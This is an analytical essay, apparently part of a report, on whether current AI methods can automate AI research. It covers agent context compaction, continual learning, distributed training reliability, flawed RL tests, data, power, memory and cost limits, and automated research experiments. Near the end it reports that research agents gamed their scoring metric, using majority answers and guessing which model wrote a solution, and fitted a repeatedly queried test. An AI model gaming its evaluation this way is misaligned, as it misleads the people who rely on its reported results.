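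A coding agent's progress is mostly in the code, which survives compaction. A search agent's findings exist only in its context, so compaction can erase more of its progress as the task goes on. Some summaries left out information, and the agent then repeated work until it ran out of actions. Others presented a tentative finding as settled, and the agent stopped too early.

Belcak and colleagues got a much more favorable result. They had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol compact their own work whenever the context reached a limit, which they set as low as 6,000 tokens. Across six benchmarks of long tasks, Opus 4.5 scored between 3.7 points lower and 5.6 points higher than with its full history, and Sol between 3.3 lower and 4.4 higher. The estimated cost fell by at least half. Even when Sol compacted after every action, its score fell by only 2.0 points on one software benchmark and 3.3 on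 a set of command-line tasks.

CompAct-Bench was a harsher test than Belcak and colleagues'. It allowed only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so an agent that had to repeat a few steps would fail, and some runs might have failed under that limit even with the full history. Belcak and colleagues' agents could look things up again, and they always kept the original task description. That is closer to how people use agents, so the 56.7% figure probably overstates the damage compaction does in practice.

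But benchmark scores can miss some of the damage. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on long research and programming tasks. They also found that the scores of two models with million-token windows hardly depended on how often the models compacted. In one benchmark, the agent must rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. In records of real users' sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

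This doesn't show up in benchmarks because the goal stays fixed and the agent can recover its progress from its files. But in the three-week project, the engineer's request to leave a file alone might appear only in the conversation. A scaffold can easily keep the original instructions word for word, but recognizing every later remark that should be permanent is harder.

After compaction, an agent also can't distinguish plans it wrote from facts it observed, because the summary mixes the two. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. The paper proposes checking each summary entry against the history while the history still exists, and deleting any entry the history doesn't support.

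Another remedy is to keep the full history and let the agent search it. In Codex, an experimental OpenAI feature lets Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search its earlier windows for details the notes leave out. This should help most when the agent knows that something is missing. Salle and colleagues found that saving the full history to a file worked no better than an ordinary summary, and the weakest model they tried it on did worse. Those models were older than Astra, though, and may have had little practice with such files. Developers can also train models to summarize better. *CompactionRL* (2026) makes writing the summary part of each RL attempt, so that the model learns to write summaries that help it finish the task.

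### The argument that workers have to learn

A popular argument holds that no amount of note-taking will turn these systems into good employees. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, wrote that people are useful at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practice. He spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast by doing tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips, and rated the models five out of ten. He could have accepted that from a new employee, who would improve, but he had no way to give a model lasting feedback.

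Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next. Nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions became. He granted that models learn within a session. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraph and showed it the result, its next suggestions improved, but it lost this understanding when the session ended. He expected summaries to be a poor substitute for that understanding outside software engineering. Even in programming, he had seen Claude Code undo a hard-won optimization after compaction because the summary left out the reason for it.

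Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reproduces his later argument about AI companies paying for RL environments that teach models particular programs, such as Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not close.

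The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also said in an interview that an agent should be like an employee or intern you would hire, but that agents could not yet do such a person's work. Willison discusses the interview in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

Patel's argument is convincing for jobs like his editors', where much of the skill consists of unwritten preferences. But the dilemma overlooks a middle option. A company could train a model in advance on everything most accountants need to know and leave it to pick up only the habits of one office from notes. The argument is also weaker for AI research than for video editing, because researchers already record much of their progress in code, logs and papers, and agents handled compaction best in coding tasks.

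### Notes and retraining as substitutes

One reply is that long contexts and good notes will substitute for learning. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz is less skeptical than Patel, and says that once he has figured out how to make AI do something, the problem is solved for good. Instructions that work for one copy of a model will work for every other copy, while an employer has to train each new employee separately. This partly makes up for how clumsy it is to teach by written instructions.

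*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways for a small model, Qwen3-8B, to learn from experience. Two of them only rewrote the model's instructions or notes. The researchers gave the model three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering financial questions and biology. GEPA, which repeatedly revises the instructions and keeps the versions that score best, raised financial accuracy by almost 40%, but the model lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology.

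The best method on this test changed the weights through self-distillation, in which the model learns new material while keeping its predictions close to those of its earlier version. Only this method finished with all three subjects at or above their starting scores. However, self-distillation was poor at replacing outdated facts, and RL was better at that. The test put written instructions at a slight disadvantage, because a real scaffold could keep a separate set for each subject and load the right one. In a separate test in which the agent's actions changed its surroundings, a growing file of notes did help.

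Frequent retraining could also substitute for learning on the job. The leading companies already release improved models every few months, and that delay may not matter much for lessons that help everyone, such as how to use a new programming tool. Retraining is less suitable for lessons about one employer. The developer would need access to private records and might have to maintain a separate version of the model for each customer. A single office's records also contain little text to train on.

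Models learn poorly from a small collection of text. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) calls the process "highly data-inefficient" and proposes expanding the collection into a large and varied synthetic one before training on it.

### Writing new facts into the weights

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this variety matters. The researchers invented facts, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold, and trained a model with 4 billion parameters on twenty of them, one after another. In one version, the model saw each fact repeated in two fixed formats. In the other, it saw 24 varied examples of each fact, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. At the end, the researchers asked new questions about the first nineteen facts. The model answered 1% correctly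 after training on repetition and 46% after training on varied examples.

Repetition also taught the facts less well to begin with. The model could often state a new fact but not use it, for instance to work out whether a container made of the metal could hold liquid nitrogen. How well the model remembered an old fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught it later ones. After they taught it ten later facts by repetition, it correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the original fact, compared with 44% to 48% when they used varied examples.

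Models usually retained some trace of the facts they forgot. Even when a model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. Better training might therefore recover some of what seems lost. For now, notes are far more reliable for this kind of knowledge. With the fact in its prompt, the original model answered 91% of questions correctly, though under more lenient marking.

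*CLaaS* (2026) cites a finding that forgetting gets worse as language models get larger, so a large model might not do better than one with 4 billion parameters. A standard remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. That is easier for a developer who still has the original training data than for a system learning from one user at a time.

Some researchers want models to update their weights while in use. It would be hard to call this the present recipe, so if AI research turned out to require it, the stronger claim would probably be false. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has long experience of the problem, but he also has a company to promote, Oak Lab, which he founded to build agents that learn continuously. No one has yet shown that his methods work in a leading language model.

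In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan reported a model that edits its own weights. According to *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026), the team gave a 27-billion-parameter model its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. The model found a pattern in its internal activity that distinguished the answers it finished from those that ran out of tokens, and changed its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points, and a second, independent editing session also brought an improvement. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) adds that larger models were better at repairing themselves after the researchers deliberately damaged them, and thinks the paper could come to look like a major turning point.

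The result is impressive, but it isn't what Patel was asking for. The model corrected one bad habit on problems with known answers. An assistant that learns on the job has to absorb hundreds of small lessons from vague feedback and retain the old ones, which O'Neill and colleagues' model failed to do.

Lasting updates to a model's weights would also make it harder to certify. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests apply to one exact set of weights. A company whose model changes every day would have to keep repeating those checks or trust that the changes were harmless. The paper describes this as a bigger drawback than the computing time, and proposes a form of training that leaves the released file unchanged. Notes avoid most of this problem because people can read, correct and delete them.

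## Engineering and supply limits on larger training runs

Pre-training, RL and long contexts all compete for the same hardware. The fourth premise of the stronger claim is that companies can keep getting enough hardware, text, power and money, and can make a very large number of chips work together.

### Splitting one run across many chips

No single chip can hold a frontier model while training it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which covers the parameter, its latest correction and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. A model with 1 trillion parameters would therefore need 16 terabytes of memory, which would fill 200 NVIDIA H100s before they processed any text.

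Developers therefore divide the work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. The groups average their corrections after every step so the copies stay identical. Within a copy, each chip may store only a slice of the parameters and fetch the rest when needed (sharding). Chips can also share the calculations inside each layer (tensor parallelism), or each take a few layers and pass the results to the next chip (pipeline parallelism).

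All of these methods require chips to exchange data, and the exchanges take longer as the cluster grows. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by training a model with 7 billion parameters on H100s, using sharding and giving every chip the same amount of text per step. When the cluster grew from 128 to 2,048 chips, the work done by each chip fell by 37%, but its power use fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts. Sixteen times as many chips therefore did about ten times as much work, and each token took about 50% more energy.

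The loss is greater when a company adds chips to finish a fixed amount of work sooner. When Fernandez and colleagues fixed each step at 32 examples and went from 16 chips to 256, each chip's output fell from 40% of its theoretical maximum to less than 15%. At those rates, 16 times as many chips work less than six times as fast. Faster chips do not solve this. The H100 calculates more than three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, but moves data only about 50% faster, so utilization fell from 60% on the A100 to 41% on the H100.

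The 37% loss comes from sharding alone, so a well-designed run would lose less. Adding tensor parallelism at 2,048 chips raised throughput by 53%, which would recover nearly all of the loss. But even with the best layouts the team found, adding chips brought diminishing returns, and frontier clusters are about 50 times larger. Because of communication, each unit of useful computation takes more chip time in a larger run, but these results don't imply a maximum size.

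### A failure every half hour

If a chip fails on average once every five years, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure roughly every 26 minutes. That failure rate is realistic, judging by Meta's training of Llama 3. *MoFa* (2025) cites 419 unexpected failures in that run over 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, which is one every three hours, or one per GPU every 5.8 years.

In ordinary training, one failure stops the whole run, because every chip needs results from the others. The system saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the training state, so that the run can resume. After a failure, it finds the faulty machine, replaces it with a spare, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since that checkpoint was saved.

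*FFTrainer* (2025) gives 30 minutes as the typical interval between checkpoints. If failures occurred at random every 26 minutes on average, a run would have only a 32% chance of reaching the next checkpoint and would spend most of its time redoing lost work. But checkpoints can be much more frequent. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that saves after every step and slows training by less than 0.9%. A three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful training.

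Restarting after a failure takes time, however often a run saves checkpoints. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that Meta's training was effective 95% to 97% of the time on about 32,000 GPUs. On 100,000 GPUs, something failed every 18 minutes and a restart took 10, leaving 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. Part of the restart was spent reconnecting the GPUs, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

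The Meta team restarted only the copy of the model that contained the fault while the other copies continued. This cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80%. The team timed recovery on 98,000 GPUs but tested the effect on the model's quality on only 256, where it found no significant harm.

Faults that corrupt numbers without stopping the machine are harder to find. During the run on 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by such faults to seven machines, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

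*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated still larger clusters, of up to 600,000 GPUs, using a method that gives several groups of GPUs the same work so that training can continue when one group fails. Training finished 40% to 50% sooner than with conventional duplication, but required two to three times the computation of a run without duplication. A company could accept this, but it would lose much of the benefit of the extra chips.

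### What broke during GPT-4.5

OpenAI's team discussed scaling up in a podcast after releasing GPT-4.5, and *GPT-4.5* collects annotated quotations from that podcast. Chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian said OpenAI could not have trained the model with the software it used for GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips, so the company had to connect several.

According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the same discussion, the project took about two years and hundreds of people. The team began the run with known problems unresolved. Failures were most common early on, because the hardware was new and engineers had not yet learned how it broke. That may also help explain why Meta had a failure every 18 minutes, when the Llama 3 rate would imply one every 30 minutes on 100,000 GPUs.

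One bug made the run crash once every hundred or thousand steps, rarely enough that it was tempting to ignore. When the engineers voted on likely causes, the correct one got the fewest votes. The bug was in a summation function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, in code that few other users ran. Fixing it also solved several problems that had seemed unrelated. At one point the estimated time to completion was two years, but it fell as the team repaired the system during the run.

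Tootoonchian said that GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what the old system could handle, and that another tenfold increase would require better fault tolerance. If gw is right that OpenAI then spent two years struggling to scale pre-training, engineering problems can delay a company for a long time. The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 suggests that they can also end suddenly. The lessons remain useful afterwards. By the time of the podcast, OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 with a much smaller team.

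The GPT-4.5 team also said it was "no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce". For some kinds of data, it had more compute than it could use well. Weights & Biases reports the team's estimate that language models need about 100,000 times as much data as people to learn the same things. The team expected to narrow this gap through many improvements of 10% or 20%, which is how researchers had earlier made better use of compute.

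OpenAI may still have been short of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who thought that AI companies had run out of GPUs for bigger runs in 2025 because they also needed them for customers and experiments. Both accounts can be true, since a company can be short of chips overall and still find that more good text would improve its largest model more than extra chips would.

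### Uneven attempts in RL

Pre-training gives every chip a similar amount of work, so the chips finish each step at about the same time. RL attempts vary much more in length. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the longest 1% of attempts on mathematics and coding were more than ten times as long as the median. Generating attempts takes 50% to 80% of the time in each RL step. Extra chips do little to speed up a single long attempt because the model writes it one token at a time.

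If a typical attempt takes two minutes and the longest takes twenty, a system that waits for every attempt leaves most of its chips idle for most of the step. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) found chips idle for up to 60% of the time in a small test with eight GPUs. Agents add further delays because they have to wait for tools. In a *PEARL* (2026) experiment on software tasks, generating attempts took 82% of the time even though it had four times as many GPUs as training.

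Throwing away the longest attempts would save time, but the model would learn less about problems that need long reasoning. Many developers instead use asynchronous RL, in which some chips update the model while others are still generating attempts. A long attempt may then come from a model several versions old, and the update may discourage a mistake that the current model no longer makes. *GAC* (2026) reports that large delays between generating an attempt and using it can make training unstable. A developer can limit the delay, but *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) notes that a strict limit leaves chips waiting again.

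Hu and colleagues' system lets each attempt finish with the version of the model that began it, while new attempts use the latest version. It limits the number of versions so that the oldest attempts don't become too outdated. In tests, it processed up to 2.1 times as much as a system that waits for every attempt, without harming learning. In production, on thousands of chips, it generated attempts up to 6.2 times faster while training a 560-billion-parameter model. Tian and colleagues sped up training by up to 2.06 times by reusing some recent attempts. They had to choose those attempts carefully, because reusing a fixed share slowed learning.

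These gains suggest that idle chips are mainly a software problem, and one that developers are solving.

### Tasks that reward the wrong thing

RL also fails if the environment gives the wrong score. A file-system error or a software crash can make a good attempt look like a failure, which teaches the model to avoid what it did right. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing such attempts before they affect training.

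Badly written tests are harder to detect. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of programming tasks from real projects. Its creators had checked that the original programmer's fix passed the tests, but not that other correct fixes would. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for unfair tests, and counted an error only if a reasonable alternative fix failed when they ran it.

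An audit of 2,001 tasks found that 55% had a test that rejected correct work. For example, one test depended on a private function that the task description never mentioned. In a sample of the tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding one missing sentence to a task description raised the model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts. Tests also accepted wrong work, which made up at least 26% of the different solutions that passed. The audit relied on AI judgment about what counts as reasonable, and two human reviewers both agreed with it on 33 of 45 sampled tests.

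Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two programming benchmarks than models trained on the same number of original tasks of similar difficulty. Dropping the tasks the model never solved did not produce the same gain, because GRPO learns nothing from such tasks and they had only wasted compute. The harmful tasks were those the model sometimes solved because its attempt happened to match an unstated detail that an unfair test required. Adding tests to catch wrong solutions made no detectable difference.

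A gain of two or three points is modest for a collection with so many errors, so RL seems to work despite a lot of bad scoring. But the audit gives another reason to be careful about a flat RL curve, since the model may be producing correct answers that the tests reject.

Building environments automatically increases the supply but brings similar problems. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that 12.4% of the tasks in unrepaired synthetic websites were impossible but marked as possible. Automatic checking and repair reduced this to 2.3%. AI systems can do much of the checking, as in the SWE-Gym audit, so better models should make good environments cheaper to build.

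### Text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. LeCun's figure of 20 to 30 trillion tokens is far lower, partly because the 300 trillion estimate allows for training on the same text several times, which increased it by a factor of two to five.

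How soon text runs out depends on how much of it a company uses per parameter. The rule of thumb for compute gives

tokens = √(tokens per parameter × compute / 6)

| Training compute | 20 tokens per parameter | 100 tokens per parameter | 2,000 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 18 trillion | 41 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 58 trillion | 129 trillion | 577 trillion |
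| 10²⁸ FLOP | 183 trillion | 408 trillion | 1,826 trillion |

The 20-token column uses the Chinchilla ratio, and the 2,000-token column uses the upper end of the range that Patel and Han say frontier companies use. At the Chinchilla ratio, the estimated stock of text is enough for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need nearly twice that stock. A company can avoid the shortage by training a larger model on less text, but the model would cost more to run.

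Repeating text helps up to a point. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that about four passes over the data cost almost nothing in quality, that useful gains continue to about 16 passes, and that they end at 40. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that repetition can also do harm, especially to large models. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

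extra loss = P × R × N/U

where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens and P a fitted constant. Doubling the model's size doubles the penalty. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the ordinary Chinchilla formula recommended 700 million parameters and ten passes, which gave a perplexity of 20.4. Lovelace and colleagues' fullest version recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which gave 17.7. They also found that strong weight decay, which keeps parameters small during training, reduced the penalty by about 70%.

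Synthetic rewrites may stretch the supply further. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had models turn web pages into tutorials, tables, and questions and answers. When natural text was plentiful, the best share of rewrites for general web text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP, even after counting the compute used for rewriting. A model trained with that share used about a tenth of the training compute of the model that wrote the rewrites. It predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than that model, but was slightly worse on average.

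Their test with limited data is more relevant to a shortage. They had only 5 billion tokens, and the model that rewrote the text was the same size as the new model and had trained on the same text. Adding the rewrites still gave better results than the best run on natural text alone at every size tested, up to 3 billion parameters. The rewriting model had no other source of facts, so the benefit must have come from presenting the same material in more ways. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar benefit from varied examples when they taught a model new facts.

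*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) shows how a company might trade compute for data. It matched its baseline with about a fifth of the data by using stronger regularization (methods such as weight decay) and combining several separately trained models. However, its experiments started from only 200 million tokens, and even Roberts and colleagues' largest runs used a ten-thousandth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

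A shortage of text should slow pre-training and make it more expensive from now until about 2030, but is unlikely to stop it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that enlarging models without adding text could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before the gains level off. They think progress after 2030 will need new methods, and expect companies to find some. Their estimate excludes two other sources, private data and the text that models generate during RL.

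### Power and chips

A million H100s would draw 620 megawatts at the 620 watts each that Fernandez and colleagues measured, not counting cooling and other equipment. If the largest training systems keep growing as they have since 2022, a single system would need about 5 gigawatts, the output of about five large nuclear reactors, by 2028 or perhaps 2030.

The difficulty of getting enough power to one place will probably slow the growth of the largest training runs through the rest of the decade, but not stop it. New power plants and grid connections can take years. Price is less of a constraint, because companies can afford to pay much more for electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about six cents of electricity an hour, while renting one might cost $2. Companies can spread a run across several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, but this adds communication delays. On Meta's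 network, a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack.

Chip supply limits scaling to a similar pace. In Transformer's late-2025 article, You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year and that a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 for months. OpenAI could have freed that many only by taking them from customers and experiments, and You did not expect a run of that size until 2027. Increasing training compute a hundredfold every two years would require a company's computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which You considered unrealistic. The same increase every three years might be feasible, but capacity would still need to grow almost fivefold a year.

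Limited chip supply now slows the growth of individual training runs. Anthropic's success with runs below 10²⁶ FLOP makes this less of a problem than it seemed in 2025, though companies also need chips for their other work.

### Memory chips

AI chips need a lot of high-bandwidth memory for training and for long contexts. This memory is made of stacked DRAM, the working memory also found in phones and computers. iClarified's *Global DRAM Production Sold Out Through 2027 as AI Demand Tightens Supply* (2026) reported in August that customers had already bought all of 2027's output of both high-bandwidth memory and ordinary DRAM.

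The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the available capacity for DRAM and NAND, the memory used for storage. IDC expects no relief until late 2028 (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*). Memory prices should keep rising through 2027, according to Wang (2026, *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*).

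So far, consumers have borne much of the shortage. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports that IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, when it expects the average price to rise by 16.5% to $682. AI companies can outbid phone makers only for a while. If they already use half of the capacity, they could at most double their share. Growth beyond that would require new factories or models that use less memory.

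Until late 2028, scarce memory will raise the price of AI hardware and limit how much of it a company can add at short notice. Companies that reserved their supply early will be less affected than newcomers.

### Money

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its theoretical maximum. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 694 million GPU-hours, which would cost $1.4 billion at an assumed $2 an hour. At the same price and utilization, 10²⁸ FLOP would cost $14 billion and 10²⁹ would cost $139 billion.

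Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with a projected $9 billion in 2025. Transformer reports that Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centers in 2025, that Alphabet planned $85 billion of capital spending, and that OpenAI's agreements could commit it to more than $1 trillion over a longer period. The leading companies can afford a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and may be able to afford one of 10²⁸ if their revenue keeps growing. A run of 10²⁹ would cost more than either Microsoft's or Alphabet's planned 2025 investment, so it probably won't happen until computing is much cheaper.

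A lack of money could stop the growth of training runs more abruptly than a lack of any other input, though there is no set date at which money runs out. A shortage of power or memory delays projects that companies still want to build. If customers stopped paying for better models, or investors no longer expected them to pay, companies could cancel those projects within months, even if larger runs would still have produced more capable systems.

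## Whether the recipe can automate AI research

The stronger claim is that the present recipe is enough to automate AI research. People use "automate" for at least three different levels of ability:

- **Speed-up.** AI makes researchers faster, while people still decide what to do and judge the results.
- **Replacement.** AI can do the work of the best human researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, call such a system a Superhuman AI Researcher. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define it, a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on this AI than have the world's best human team with no AI.
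- **Closed loop.** AI runs the whole cycle of choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results, with nobody stepping in. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the full version, in which a system designs and develops its own successor, and adds, "We are not there yet."

These levels don't have to arrive in order. An agent can run the whole research loop on a small problem long before it could replace a good researcher, and a company whose AI could replace its researchers might still let people choose the experiments. The stronger claim requires AI that can at least replace researchers.

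### Experiments that a program can score

METR compared agents with people in November 2024 using RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making chip code run faster. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried things much faster than people but gained less from extra time. RE-Bench is evidence about whether agents can replace human researchers, but only on short engineering tasks, and the models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, are long out of date.

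*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that proposes ideas, tests them and uses the results to propose more, applied to two small research problems. A model writes a batch of research ideas in ordinary language. For each idea, a model drafts ten versions of the code changes and gets up to two chances to correct versions that don't fit the existing code. The system runs the experiment on GPUs and returns a score. In the next round, the model that writes ideas is given the earlier results, combines ideas that beat the starting code, and proposes others unlike those already tried.

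The pre-training problem was to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The post-training problem was to improve on GRPO when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The researchers ran ten rounds of 80 ideas for pre-training and 50 for post-training.

| | Post-training: accuracy | Pre-training: time to reach the loss |
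|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best model-written recipe | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human recipe | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human figure for post-training comes from the best student in a Stanford course where the same problem was an assignment. The pre-training figure comes from a public leaderboard, where competitors had made training 17 times as fast since 2024, compared with 1.8 times for the models. The comparison is unequal because the competitors had much longer and could build on each other's entries, but the models were still a long way from the best known solution.

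The models also ran out of good ideas early, except for Claude Opus 4.5, which kept improving with more rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found the winning post-training recipe by the second round. It removed two parts of GRPO and carefully tuned the settings, but did not improve on the recipe afterwards. GPT-5 also stalled early.

Si and colleagues then used RL to train the model that wrote the ideas, with the experimental result as the reward. The model's ideas improved on average, but its best idea did not, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. This is a serious weakness in research, where one excellent idea is worth more than a better average. The narrowing also fits the earlier finding that RL tends to reduce the variety of a model's strategies.

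Agents built on a newer model did better on a different problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work out how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can label the examples. AI safety researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

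PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with true labels, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and got 0.23, which would be 64.6% in this example. The agents got 0.97, or 79.4%, within five days. They used 800 agent-hours in total, which cost about $18,000.

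The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, analyzed the results and shared their findings on a forum. But people had chosen the problem and how to score progress on it. The agents also improved much faster when people gave each one a different starting direction. Without those directions, they soon converged on a few approaches.

Some of their findings did not carry over. The researchers took two ideas that had worked on chat data and tried them on mathematics and code. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there. The researchers also applied one of the top ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they extracted the model's preferences badly,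 so the idea itself may not be at fault.

The agents also looked for ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. On code, they grouped solutions by which model seemed to have written them and worked out which groups were more often right. The main result comes from chat data partly because chat data was harder to game in these ways. But the agents could still submit as often as they liked and see their score each time, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting that particular test.

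These two studies are evidence that a closed loop works on small problems with a reliable score that takes little compute to obtain. Wen and colleagues' training runs took less than two hours each, and Si and colleagues' pre-training runs took 25 minutes. A frontier run takes months, and much of the difficulty of frontier research is knowing what to test before starting one.

### How much faster researchers work

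Most evidence from inside AI companies is about how much AI speeds up work, and much of it is self-reported. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Respondents estimated that the tools made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR expects the speed estimates to overstate the gain in value, and sees tentative reasons to doubt the size of the estimates in general.

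Output figures are larger but harder to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a strong one. In another internal test, Anthropic has each new model make training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. That is a remarkable engineering result, but success on this task can be measured exactly, by running time.

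Anthropic also tried to measure how much of its research AI carries out. It sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how staff did each kind of task, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the level of automation. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The evidence for the exact percentages is weak because Claude was grading its own maker's use of Claude, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

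### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR, an outside group, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, compute, headcount and AI use. On November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

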